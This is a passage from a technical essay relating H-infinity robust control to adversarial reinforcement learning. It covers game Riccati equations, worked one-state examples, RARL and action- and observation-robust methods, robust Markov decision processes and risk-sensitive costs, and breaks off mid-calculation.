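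|z|² + V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) < wᵀRw w.

V acts as stored energy. At each step, the output energy is at most the weighted disturbance energy plus the decrease in V. Summing over time from V = 0, P therefore certifies that the total output energy is at most the total weighted disturbance energy. For a fixed K, the inequality is linear in P, so a standard semidefinite program can find such a P.

For the game's gain, K = −5.4957, P = 35 is a certificate. The matrix then has diagonal entries −1.99 and −1.29 and off-diagonal entries −1.19, and its determinant is positive, so it is negative definite. Every P between 33.97 and 84.6 is also a certificate, and the lower end of this range is the worst-case cost. The gain K = −4.6 stabilises the undisturbed system, but no P is a certificate for it.

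### Five gains at one price

The table below shows the solutions to the equations for five gains, all with Rw = 2.0736. The last column is the largest cost that any disturbance can produce from x = 1, after subtracting the adversary's penalty for the disturbance. The norms differ from those given earlier for the same plant because the output now includes control effort, D is −0.15, and the result is divided by 1.44.

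| Gain K | Normalised norm ‖T(K)‖∞ | Undisturbed cost from x = 1 | Worst penalised cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1.325 | 36.7 | infinite |
| −5.20 (LQR) | 0.861 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| −5.50 (game) | 0.753 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| −6 (H-infinity optimum) | 0.634 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| −6.6 | 0.953 | 48.1 | 54.1 |

The robustly stabilising gains lie between about −6.66 and −4.95, well inside the stabilising interval from −8.22 to −3.78. At K = −4.6, which is outside the robust range, the cost without disturbance is slightly lower than at the H-infinity optimum, but an adversary penalised 2.0736 per unit of disturbance energy can raise the cost without limit. This affects training methods that start from such a gain.

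LQR has the lowest undisturbed cost, the game's gain has the lowest worst penalised cost, and −6 has the lowest norm. Moving from LQR to the game's gain raises the undisturbed cost by 2 per cent and lowers the norm by 13 per cent. Moving to −6 brings the total reduction in the norm to 26 per cent, with the 15 per cent rise in cost already noted. LQR already keeps the norm below 1 on this plant, so a designer who only needed to meet that limit would not have to solve the game. Solving the game at a given disturbance penalty yields a controller whose norm is below the level set by that penalty, but the norm reaches its minimum only as the penalty approaches its critical value. Mixed design, which Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) analyse in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, instead lowers an average cost while keeping the norm below a limit.

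The norm has a corner at its minimum, where the gain K is −6. For gains between −6 and −3.78, the closed-loop factor is positive and the worst sinusoidal disturbance is a constant push. For gains below −6, the factor is negative and the worst disturbance changes sign at every step. At −6, the factor is zero and the loop amplifies all frequencies equally. Zhang and colleagues note that the norm can be non-smooth in K, which complicates minimising it with gradient methods.

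### Who moves first and what each player sees

Control theorists tried minimax design long before H-infinity control. According to *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008), researchers recognised the role of game theory in the 1960s and early 1970s. Their attempts did not produce sufficiently general methods because the theory of dynamic games was still at an early stage, particularly in its treatment of information, meaning what each player knows when it acts.

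In the game above, the protagonist chooses u(t) from x(t) without seeing w(t). As long as S is positive definite, the expression inside the Bellman equation is convex in u and concave in w, so min-max equals max-min at each step and the order of moves does not affect the value. The order does affect how low the critical level is. A protagonist who sees the push before acting can cancel much of it, so in the one-number system the return on a unit push falls from D²P to D²P/(1 + B²P), and the critical level drops from 0.912 to 1/3. The protagonist achieves 1/3 by cancelling every push completely with u = −w/3, which keeps the state at zero. At levels between 1/3 and 0.912, the protagonist can win only by moving second. A controller on a real machine usually detects a gust only through its effect on the state, so 0.912 is the relevant limit.

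Other systems need more elaborate conditions for the two orders to agree. *On the Value of Linear Quadratic Zero-sum Difference Games with Multiplicative Randomness* (2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for systems in which random factors multiply terms in the dynamics. For the matrix-valued systems in *Optimal Control and Dissipativity of Linear Hermitian Matrix-Valued Dynamical Systems*, a condition that separates the two players' effects is unnecessary when the controller has direct access to the disturbance.

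Feedback matters more in a game than in LQR. Without disturbances, an LQR controller could compute all its inputs in advance and do equally well. Bernhard shows that when both players of the soft-constrained game must fix their whole sequences in advance, an open-loop saddle point exists only if a second Riccati equation, with no control term, has a solution. The control term is missing because the protagonist cannot react to a push, so the adversary gains what it would from pushing an uncontrolled plant. Without control, the one-number system multiplies its state by 2.7 at each step, and in the discrete-time version of the calculation the open-loop saddle point no longer exists once the game lasts five steps. Only the protagonist needs feedback, however. Bernhard also proves that the feedback law u = −K*x and the worst disturbance sequence, fixed in advance, form a saddle point whenever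 the game Riccati equation has a solution over the whole horizon.

Bernhard reports a result of Mageirou that, over an infinite horizon, the game may have the value xᵀPx even though the adversary's feedback law is not an equilibrium strategy. The published saddle point for the one-number system is an example. If the adversary is committed to w = −0.8834x, the penalty on w at each step is 2.0736 × 0.8834² x² = 1.62x². This is subtracted from a state term of only x², so the net weight on the state is negative. The protagonist can then set u = 0 and let the state multiply by 2.83 at every step, which drives the total to minus infinity. K* is therefore the best reply to L* only among gains that keep the loop stable. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) identifies this possibly indefinite state weight as a key difference from standard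 LQR. The robustness guarantee still holds, since it relies only on the protagonist playing K*.

Replacing the penalty on w with a hard limit removes the concavity in w. Suppose the next state in a one-step problem is x + u + w, the adversary must keep |w| ≤ 1, and the protagonist minimises u² + (x + u + w)². From x = 0, a protagonist who commits first does best with u = 0, which gives a value of 1 whether the adversary chooses w = 1 or w = −1. If the adversary commits first, for example to w = 1, the protagonist's best response is u = −½, which gives ½. Because the two orders give different values, there is no saddle point without randomisation. There is one if the adversary chooses between w = 1 and w = −1 with equal probability. When |x| ≥ 1, pushing outward is always best for the adversary, so neither player needs to randomise. *Design of minimax controllers for linear systems with nonzero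 initial conditions* finds the same division in multi-step linear-quadratic problems with hard bounds, where some initial states have a saddle point in pure strategies and the others have one only in mixed policies.

The protagonist may see only noisy measurements, as in LQG. Bernhard's treatment of this case uses two Riccati equations, the game equation for P and one for Σ that resembles the Kalman filter equation. A level γ is attainable if suitable solutions exist and ρ(ΣP) < γ². The controller applies the state-feedback gain to a "worst case state" instead of the most likely state. The equation for Σ also contains Q, so the estimate, unlike a Kalman filter's, depends on which errors the designer most wants to avoid. The design also guarantees a bound on the closed-loop norm, which LQG does not.

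### Nonlinear systems

The energy demand makes sense for nonlinear systems too, although frequency response does not. van der Schaft (1992), in *L2-Gain Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Nonlinear State Feedback H∞ Control*, considers systems in continuous time of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + k(x)w,

with an equilibrium at x = 0 and an output that consists of h(x) and u. The closed loop has energy gain at most γ if, starting from the equilibrium,

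∫(|h(x)|² + |u|²)dt ≤ γ² ∫|w|²dt

over every time interval and for every disturbance of finite energy. For a stable linear system, the smallest such γ is the H-infinity norm.

The Bellman equation for the corresponding game is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

0 = min over u, max over w of [½|h|² + ½|u|² − ½γ²|w|² + Vₓ(f + gu + kw)],

where Vₓ is the row of partial derivatives of V. The minimising input is u = −gᵀVₓᵀ, and the worst disturbance is w = γ⁻²kᵀVₓᵀ. Substituting both gives

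Vₓ f + ½Vₓ(γ⁻²kkᵀ − ggᵀ)Vₓᵀ + ½|h|² = 0.

Van der Schaft proves that if a smooth V ≥ 0 with V(0) = 0 solves this equation, the feedback u = −gᵀVₓᵀ gives the closed loop an energy gain of at most γ. The proof completes the same two squares as in the linear case and integrates over time. It still works if the left side is at most 0. For a linear system with V = ½xᵀPx, the equation becomes the continuous-time game Riccati equation.

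With one state variable, the equation can be solved by hand. Take dx/dt = x³ + u + w with h(x) = x, and let c = 1 − 1/γ². The equation is quadratic in the slope V′, and the solution with V ≥ 0 has

V′(x) = x(x² + √(x⁴ + c)) / c.

The equation has no smooth solution for γ ≤ 1, which illustrates Morimoto and Doya's remark that no solution exists when γ is too small. For γ = 2, the feedback near the origin is approximately u = −1.15x. Linearising the system first would give this linear law for all states. Under that law, the state diverges from any starting point beyond 1.07, even without a disturbance, because the cubic term exceeds the control there. The nonlinear law grows with the cube of the state and keeps the gain below 2 everywhere.

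Van der Schaft's general results are also local. If the linearised problem is solvable at level γ, a smooth V exists near the equilibrium, but it is not guaranteed to extend further. If a smooth feedback achieves gain γ for the nonlinear system, its linearisation achieves γ for the linearised system. The linear calculation therefore gives a lower limit on the gain that smooth nonlinear feedback can achieve. He also proves a converse theorem, that a feedback with gain γ implies a solution of the inequality. The theorem requires that the disturbance can drive the closed loop from the equilibrium to any state, and that a function defined as an optimum over all disturbances is smooth. He acknowledges that designers usually do not know this function explicitly, and that it is generally difficult to check whether every state is reachable.

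V is also harder to compute in the nonlinear case. For a linear system, a symmetric matrix P with n(n + 1)/2 independent entries describes V completely, but for a nonlinear system V is an unknown function of n variables. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for a pendulum, which has two state variables, and 10²⁴ for a machine with twelve. Morimoto and Doya therefore used a function approximator for V instead of a grid and trained it on simulated trajectories.

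## Adversarial reinforcement learning in the language of control

### A reward for withstanding disturbances

Morimoto and Doya, who published their method in 2000 and again in a journal in 2005, turn the H-infinity game into a learning problem. They add γ²|w|² to the protagonist's reward, which penalises the adversary for the energy of its disturbance w. When the reward is quadratic, the protagonist maximises −J, where J is the objective of the H-infinity game, except that a reward s seconds ahead is weighted by e^(−s/τ). A larger time constant τ gives later rewards more weight.

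The method, called actor-disturber-critic, learns three functions. The actor is the protagonist, the disturber is the adversary, and the critic estimates the value V. Both players add a little random noise to their outputs. The critic then computes the temporal-difference error, q − V/τ + dV/dt, where q is the augmented reward. A positive error means the last moment went better than the critic predicted. The actor then shifts its output towards the noise it just added, and the disturber shifts its output away from its own noise. Neither needs a model of the dynamics. A second version uses a model of how u and w enter the dynamics, and computes both from the slope of V, as in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

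The first test was a pendulum linearised around its upright position, with γ = 2. In the model-based version, the critic's estimate of P converged to the Riccati solution. In the model-free version, the gains of the actor and the disturber came close to the analytic ones over about 300 trials. Learning started from a stabilising controller that Morimoto and Doya had designed beforehand. In the notation used here, the equation they compared against is

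AᵀP + PA + P(γ⁻²DDᵀ − BR⁻¹Bᵀ)P + Q = P/τ.

The H-infinity equation has zero on the right instead of P/τ. Moving P/τ to the left has the same effect as replacing A with A − I/(2τ), so the learner found the exact H-infinity solution for a plant that is easier to stabilise than the real pendulum. As τ grows, this solution approaches the H-infinity solution for the real pendulum.

The second test was the full nonlinear task of swinging the pendulum up and balancing it. Both the robust learner and a standard one trained with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and both succeeded under those conditions, though the standard controller needed fewer swings. With a mass of 3 kg and friction of 0.3, the robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but the standard one failed.

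In the pendulum's equation, tripling the mass is equivalent to cutting the motor's strength to a third, because gravity accelerates a heavy pendulum as fast as a light one but a given torque accelerates it less. In the training model, this is a disturbance of −⅔u at the motor. The friction adds a small term proportional to speed. The reward includes a penalty of 0.04u², and γ is 0.22. A controller that attains this level without discounting keeps the energy of 0.2u below 0.22² times that of w, so its gain from w to u is at most 1.1. By the small gain theorem, the balanced pendulum then stays stable under any error from u to w with a gain below 0.91, and the gain here is ⅔. The calculation does not cover the friction, the swing-up itself or the approximation errors of a learned V, but it suggests that the success was not just luck. The evidence is still limited to one altered pendulum in simulation.

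### Discounting and stability

The term P/τ matters for stability. For LQR in continuous time, *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that the real closed-loop matrix equals the shifted plant's closed-loop matrix plus I/(2τ). A solution that stabilises the shifted plant can therefore leave the real plant unstable unless τ is large enough.

In discrete time, a linear feedback law has a finite discounted cost from every starting state exactly when √δ(A − BK) is stable, that is, ρ(A − BK) < 1/√δ. For δ = 0.95, the limit is 1.026. A closed-loop factor of 1.02 meets this condition, since 0.95 × 1.02² ≈ 0.988 < 1, but the state doubles every 35 steps.

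An optimal policy can have the same defect. Consider the plant x(t+1) = 1.02x(t) + u(t) with a cost of x² + Ru². Undiscounted LQR stabilises it for any R > 0. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, solving the Riccati equation shows that the optimal loop is unstable once R exceeds about 1,530, because letting the state grow then has a lower discounted cost than stopping it.

De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give a stranger example, a two-state plant with eigenvalues of ±0.97, which is stable without control. The discounted optimal controller destabilises it when the discount factor δ is between 0.02 and 0.12, but not when δ is smaller or larger. Their test for establishing stability from the learned value function works on this plant for δ of at least 0.30, whereas an earlier test requires at least 0.97. Discounting also causes a problem for learning algorithms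 that need a safe starting point, because an initial policy with finite discounted cost may not be stabilising. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) points this out and derives a lower bound on the discount factor that guarantees stability for the policies that follow.

Discounting also distorts the measure of robustness. If both players discount, the H-infinity requirement becomes

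Σ δᵗ|z(t)|² ≤ γ² Σ δᵗ|w(t)|².

Rescaling every signal by δ^(t/2) turns this into an ordinary H-infinity bound for a loop with √δ(A − BK) in place of A − BK and √δD in place of D. Take D = 1 and δ = 0.95. For a closed-loop factor of 0.99, the true gain from w to x is 100, but the discounted gain is 28. For the unstable factor of 1.02, the loop has no finite gain, but the discounted gain is 167. A learner could therefore solve the discounted game perfectly and still overstate how much modelling error its controller can withstand.

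### Forces with a ceiling and no price

Pinto and colleagues describe RARL as an extension of Morimoto and Doya's method to deep neural networks, and state that they model the problem as H-infinity control. But their adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's reward. This reward omits the term γ²|w|², and the only limit on the adversary is its maximum force.

Training alternates between the two players. The protagonist trains for several rounds with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, while the adversary's policy stays fixed. Then the adversary trains in the same way while the protagonist's policy stays fixed. Both players see the state and act simultaneously. The five tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that most later work also uses. Depending on the task, the adversary pushes on the pole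 of an inverted pendulum, the torso and feet of HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), the middle of a three-link Swimmer, the foot of the one-legged Hopper, or both feet of the two-legged Walker2d.

A control engineer would describe this adversary by the peak of its signal rather than its energy. For a linear loop, the corresponding measure is the peak gain, the largest output that a disturbance of size at most 1 at every step can cause. If a unit disturbance at a single step produces the outputs m₀, m₁, m₂, … at successive steps, the worst disturbance has signs that make all the contributions add up, and the peak gain is |m₀| + |m₁| + |m₂| + …. A design that minimises the peak gain need not minimise the H-infinity norm, which can be smaller. With outputs 1, 1, −1 and then zero, the peak gain is 3 and the H-infinity norm is √5 ≈ 2.24.

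Even this match covers only the class of disturbances. RARL's adversary tries to reduce the total reward, which for a walking robot depends mostly on forward speed, rather than maximize the largest deviation of an output. A single γ also cannot turn the ceiling into an energy penalty, because a separate limit at each step would need a separate penalty weight at each step. Obtaining the H-infinity game would require subtracting γ²|w|² from the adversary's reward and removing the ceiling, or at least setting it high enough that it never binds.

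Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds, with and without an adversary. When tested without disturbances, the adversarially trained policies earned a higher mean reward on the four harder tasks, and their results on Hopper varied much less between seeds. The best policy of each kind earned the following rewards.

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
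| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The gains are 7 per cent on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent on Walker2d, with none on Swimmer or Hopper. The main benefit for Hopper was therefore that fewer training runs failed, which is valuable but concerns the reliability of training more than the robustness of a finished controller.

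Pinto and colleagues ran three further tests of robustness. They first trained a fresh adversary against each frozen policy, and the RARL policies lost less reward. This was to be expected, because those policies had been trained against adversaries of the same kind. The tests with altered physics are more informative. The RARL policies kept more of their reward when the mass of the torso (or of the pole) differed from its training value, and also when friction differed on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. When mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better for most combinations.

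The adversary's behaviour suggests why the protagonist's robustness extended to changes in friction. When Hopper's foot was on the ground, the learned force counteracted gravity and reduced friction, so the protagonist had in effect practised on slippery ground. However, the baseline was trained without any disturbances, so the results do not show whether a learned adversary is better than random pushes or randomised masses.

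### Errors in the action

An adversary can also interfere with the protagonist's commands. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two such games, each with one parameter α. In the probabilistic game, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability α. In the noisy game, the system always executes the mixture (1 − α)u + αū, where u is the protagonist's action and ū is the adversary's. They compare the probabilistic game to a sudden shove and the noisy game to a robot that is heavier or lighter than expected.

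The two games differ in whether the players need to randomise. In the probabilistic game, if Q(x, u) is the value of executing u in state x, the expected value of a step is

(1 − α) Q(x, u) + α Q(x, ū).

Each player's choice affects only its own term, so the best u does not depend on ū and the order of moves does not matter. Tessler and colleagues prove that this game has a saddle point in deterministic policies and that a form of policy iteration converges to its value. They also show that it is a special case of a robust Markov decision process. In the noisy game, the value is Q(x, (1 − α)u + αū), where the choices interact, and Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy may have to be random. The choices also interacted in the one-step example with a hard-bounded force, which is why committing first left the protagonist one unit worse off.

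For a linear plant, the noisy game is easy to translate:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + (1 − α)B u(t) + αB ū(t).

The actuator loses a fraction α of its strength, and a disturbance enters through the same channel with D = αB. With B = −0.6 and α = 0.25, the remaining actuator strength is (1 − α)B = −0.45 and D = −0.15, the values in the one-number system. If the adversary were penalized for energy and its action were unbounded, this would be the H-infinity game solved earlier. Here, the only constraint on the adversary's action ū is that it must lie in the protagonist's action range.

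That limit has an advantage over a fixed ceiling on force because it lets the adversary imitate a weak actuator however large the command. If the range is symmetric, the adversary can choose ū = cu for any c between −1 and 1, which multiplies the command by 1 − α + αc. With α = 0.1, it can imitate any actuator that delivers between 80 and 100 per cent of the intended force, but not one that delivers more.

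Tessler and colleagues trained neural networks with both criteria, tuning the settings on Hopper and then using them on other MuJoCo tasks. On most tasks, both criteria beat a non-robust baseline, whether or not the robot's mass changed. On Hopper, the probabilistic game worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy game showed no clear pattern. On InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training, possibly because an adversary of that strength prevents the protagonist from learning to balance. Giving the adversary more updates than the protagonist lowered performance, although in theory the order of optimisation should not matter in the probabilistic game. The proof assumes exact optimisation, which neural networks do not provide.

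Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do without a second policy. Their adversary adds an error of size at most ε to each component of the action, which for a linear plant means D = B. The Bellman equation for the critic contains the worst such error directly:

Q(x, u) = r(x, u) + δ · E[ min over |v| ≤ ε of Q(x′, u′ + v) ],

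where x′ is the next state and u′ the policy's action there. They prove that repeated application converges to the policy's value against its best possible adversary. This is the same inner step that completing the square performs in the linear-quadratic game. With a neural network as critic there is no square to complete, so the algorithm searches for the worst v by following the critic's gradient. The search can miss the true minimum, and the critic can be wrong about it.

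Nie and colleagues tested their method by adding it to TD3, an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy, and attacked each trained policy with errors from a critic trained against it. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the reward under the strongest attack was 2853, compared with 719 for plain TD3, and the undisturbed reward rose from 5548 to 6228. On Hopper, the reward under attack rose less, from 621 to 914, and even the robust policy lost three quarters of its undisturbed reward.

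They also trained Tessler and colleagues' two versions and reported the better score in each case. On HalfCheetah, the better version scored 1461 without any attack, while plain TD3 scored 9745. This conflicts with Tessler and colleagues' finding that action robustness usually improves undisturbed performance. Different base algorithms and tuning may explain the conflict, which is a reason to be cautious about a ranking from a single laboratory.

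### Errors in the observation

Suppose instead that the adversary leaves the plant alone and corrupts what the protagonist sees. With linear feedback and an observation error v, the input is u = −K(x + v), and the closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = (A − BK) x(t) − BK v(t).

Sensor error enters the plant as a disturbance with D = −BK. Unlike a gust of wind, it acts on the machine only through the controller, so the protagonist's gain determines how much damage it does. In the one-number system, a sensor error of at most 1 can push the state as far as 5.6 with K = −4.6, 3.7 with the LQR gain and 2.7 with K = −6. No fixed gain can lower this maximum below 2.7, because an unstable plant requires a strong reaction to sensor readings. A controller with memory could compare successive observations, as the Kalman filter does.

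In reinforcement learning, the adversary usually has to keep each component of the observation within ε of its true value. One approach trains the adversary as a second learner, in alternation with the protagonist. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, note that this doubles the number of simulation steps. They instead derive the adversary from the protagonist's critic, under what they call a soft constraint, a penalty proportional to the divergence between the adversary's distribution of errors and a fixed reference distribution. If the penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the optimal adversary has a closed form. It draws each false observation with a probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(−V/κ), where V is the protagonist's value after acting on that observation and κ is the weight of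 the penalty.

The reference is uniform over the permitted range, so the limit ε still applies, and the penalty discourages the adversary from being predictable rather than from pushing hard. This differs from the soft constraint of H-infinity control, which penalizes the disturbance's energy. A normal reference with mean zero and variance σ² would also penalize energy, because shifting the mean by v would produce a divergence of |v|²/(2σ²).

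Nakanishi and colleagues compared methods by their lowest average reward across a set of attacks. On HalfCheetah, the standard learner SAC fell from 10,985 to −51. One version of the new method fell only from 6,027 to 4,647, though its reward without attacks was 45% lower than SAC's. An alternating method needed six times as many simulation steps and fell to 1,823. On Walker2d, however, a simpler technique that only penalises the policy for reacting differently to nearby observations did slightly better than the new method, with 5,180 against 4,981. In the linear case, such a penalty discourages large gains, which directly reduces D = −BK. The scores under attack are upper limits on the true worst case, because a stronger attack might lower them further.

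### Errors in the physical parameters

The most direct way to prepare for an error in the simulated mass is to let the adversary choose the mass. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) assumes a simulator with adjustable parameters and a known range for each. The critic takes these parameters as an extra input, so the gradient of its output shows which way to move them to hurt the protagonist. Because the worst value may lie at several separate points, the algorithm tracks five candidates and trains the protagonist against the worst of them.

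It matters whether the parameters stay fixed for an episode or change at every step. Suppose that a closed loop with two states depends on a parameter θ between 0 and 1 through the matrix

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Next state 1** | 0 | 1.9θ |
| **Next state 2** | 1.9(1 − θ) | 0 |

The loop's eigenvalues are ±1.9√(θ(1 − θ)), which are at most 0.95 in magnitude, so the loop is stable for every constant θ. An adversary that alternates between θ = 0 and θ = 1 multiplies the first state by 3.61 every two steps. Control theory uses the real version of μ for constant parameters and the scaled upper bound with a constant D for parameters that vary arbitrarily in time. A robot's mass does not change between steps, so protection against the time-varying case is conservative, meaning stricter than necessary.

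Tanabe and colleagues' results agree with this. They tested 19 combinations of MuJoCo task and parameter range and recorded each policy's average reward at the worst point on a grid of parameter values. Their method did better on 17 of the 19 combinations than one that assumes a new worst parameter at every step, when both were built on DDPG.

Domain randomisation was harder to beat. It optimises only the average over the range, yet its worst-case score was higher than that of the full method, which is built on TD3, on 6 of the 19 tasks, including the two with deliberately narrow ranges. When performance varies little over the range, a policy that is good on average is also good in the worst case, and the easier optimisation gives the better result. An adaptation of RARL, in which the adversary sets parameters instead of forces, scored below domain randomisation on 18 tasks. Part of that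 gap may come from the base learner, because RARL used DDPG and domain randomisation used the newer TD3. But Tanabe and colleagues' method also beat RARL on all 19 tasks when both used DDPG. They attribute this to RARL's alternating updates.

The following table sets each formulation beside its nearest relative in control theory.

| Adversary's channel | Limit | Objective | Control counterpart | Exactness |
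|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance input w (actor-disturber-critic) | None, but pays γ²\|w\|² | Discounted reward plus γ²\|w\|² | H-infinity state feedback | Exact for linear dynamics and quadratic reward without discounting; otherwise exact for a shifted plant |
| Forces on chosen body parts (RARL) | Size at each step | Total reward | Bound on peak response | Same disturbances, different objective |
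| Action, replaced at random | Probability α | Expected discounted reward | Actuator that fails at random | Exact as a robust Markov decision process, not as an H-infinity problem |
| Action, mixed or shifted | Share α or size ε | Discounted reward | Bounded disturbance at the plant input, D = αB or D = B | Same plant, but energy is free |
| Observation | Size ε, sometimes with a charge for predictability | Discounted reward | Sensor error, D = −BK | Same loop under linear feedback, different limit and objective |
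| Parameters, fixed for an episode | Known range | Expected reward at the worst value | Constant real uncertainty (μ) | Same set of models, but μ measures stability, not reward |
| Parameters, changing at each step | Known range | Discounted reward | Time-varying structured uncertainty | Same set of models, again with reward in place of stability |

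## Uncertain transition probabilities, risk-sensitive costs and regularisation

An adversary can be built into the equations instead of trained as a second learner. Nie and colleagues, for example, included the worst-case action error directly in the critic's Bellman equation. Robust Markov decision processes do the same for errors in the transition probabilities. In risk-sensitive control and entropy-regularised learning, the objective contains no explicit adversary, but one appears when the objective is rewritten algebraically.

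### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single distribution for the next state x′ after action u in state x with a set 𝒫(x, u) of candidates, and the protagonist plans for the worst of them:

V(x) = max over u, min over p in 𝒫(x, u) of Σ p(x′) [r(x, u, x′) + δV(x′)].

Researchers call the adversary who picks p "nature". *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who already recognised its resemblance to a zero-sum game. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the theory around this equation in 2005. Applying the equation's right-hand side to two guesses for V shrinks the largest difference between them to at most δ times its former size, so repeated application converges to a single solution, as in the ordinary case.

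𝒫(x, u) usually contains every distribution within some distance of an estimated one. Suppose three next states have values 10, 6 and 0, there is no immediate reward, and δ = 0.9. A bold action reaches them with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and nature may move up to 0.2 of the probability between states. A cautious action reaches the state with value 6 with estimated probability 1, and nature may move only up to 0.05. In the worst case, nature moves as much probability as it can from the best reachable state to the worst.

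| Action | Estimated probabilities | Estimated value | Worst probabilities | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 6.66 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 4.86 |
| Cautious | 0, 1, 0 | 5.40 | 0, 0.95, 0.05 | 5.13 |

The ordinary Bellman equation picks the bold action and the robust one picks the cautious action.

### Rectangularity

The equation lets nature choose the worst-case transition distribution separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the set of possible models is rectangular, meaning that it is a Cartesian product, so any distribution allowed for one state-action pair can occur with any distribution allowed for another.

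In the strictest version, nature chooses after seeing the action, and the protagonist does not need to randomise. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied a weaker version in which nature's choices are independent across states but not across actions. Nature chooses its distributions for all the actions in a state before seeing which one the protagonist draws, so the protagonist may do better by randomising, as in matching pennies. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and δ = ½ in which the best policy takes one of the actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

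Physical errors are rarely rectangular, because an error in a mass, for example, changes the transitions in every state together. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much this can matter. A system has two states and no choice of action, and it earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The next state is state 0 with unknown probability λ, whatever the current state. If λ is fixed, the system stays put with probability at least 1/2 at every step after the first. With δ = 0.9 and a start in state 0, the expected total reward is then at least about 4.99. Under a rectangular model, λ can be 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, so the system switches at every step and earns nothing.

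Nature could achieve the same result by alternating λ over time. Grand-Clément proves the general result that, for a policy that depends only on the current state, a nature that sees the state and chooses again at every step does exactly as much harm as one that fixes a separate choice for each state. Assuming a rectangular set is therefore equivalent to assuming that the parameters may change from step to step.

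Control theory makes a similar assumption when it lets Δ vary with time, as in the two-state loop that only a changing θ could destabilise. The small gain theorem limits the energy Δ puts out relative to what it has taken in over the whole run, so Δ can store a signal and release it later, whereas nature has a separate limit at each step and cannot carry unused budget forward. But both adversaries can do things that a misjudged mass cannot, so both models overstate the harm of a fixed unknown parameter.

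The overstatement also arises because a protagonist can learn a fixed parameter. For example, a machine has two buttons, one leading to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and it returns to the start after each visit. The wiring is fixed but unknown to the protagonist. Without memory, the best policy is to choose a button at random every time, which guarantees an expected discounted reward of 2.37 for δ = 0.9. With memory, the protagonist can choose at random once, see the result and press the right button from then on, which guarantees 4.29. If nature could rewire the machine before each press, no policy could guarantee more than 2.37, even with memory. A designer who assumes rewiring when there is none therefore gives up 45 per cent of the guaranteed value.

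Designers accept this loss because without rectangularity the adversary is less powerful but the problem can be intractable. Even evaluating one given policy is NP-hard. The proof Grand-Clément presents turns a map of cities and one-way roads into a decision process. The traveller earns 1 on each visit to the home city, and nature chooses the probabilities of taking each road. The probabilities entering each city, like those leaving it, must sum to 1. Nature minimises the traveller's reward by delaying every return for as long as possible. It can reach the theoretical minimum only if some route passes through every city exactly once before coming home, and deciding whether such a route exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

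Recent papers specify which of these problems they solve. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the control problem can differ depending on whether transition rows are uncertain separately or a single unknown model is chosen at the outset. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also considers a single budget, shared by all states and actions, for the whole model's deviation. This is less conservative than separate budgets, but the learning algorithm's guarantee gets worse as the uncertainty set becomes less rectangular.

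### An exponential cost and its hidden adversary

Risk-sensitive control starts from a known noise distribution and changes how the designer weighs the outcomes. Jacobson posed the linear version in 1973. Instead of the expected cost E[C], the designer minimises

(2/β) log E exp(βC/2), with β > 0.

For small β this is approximately the mean of C plus β/4 times its variance, and as β approaches zero it becomes the ordinary expected cost. For larger β the exponential gives most of the weight to the worst outcomes.

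The hidden adversary changes the distribution of the noise. Let p be the distribution in the model and q any other distribution. The relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Now define the tilted distribution

q*(w) = p(w) exp(βC(w)/2) / Z, with Z = E_p exp(βC/2).

Substituting q* into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every q,

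KL(q‖q*) = KL(q‖p) − (β/2) E_q[C] + log Z.

The left side is never negative and is zero at q = q*. Rearranging therefore gives

(2/β) log E_p exp(βC/2) = max over q of { E_q[C] − (2/β) KL(q‖p) }.

The right side is a zero-sum game in which the adversary may choose any noise distribution but incurs a penalty of 2/β per unit of relative entropy. A designer who minimises the exponential cost is playing this game, and a small β means a large penalty for changing the noise distribution.

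A single noise variable shows both sides of the identity. Let w have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the cost be w². The expected exponential is (1 − β)^(−½), so the risk-sensitive cost is

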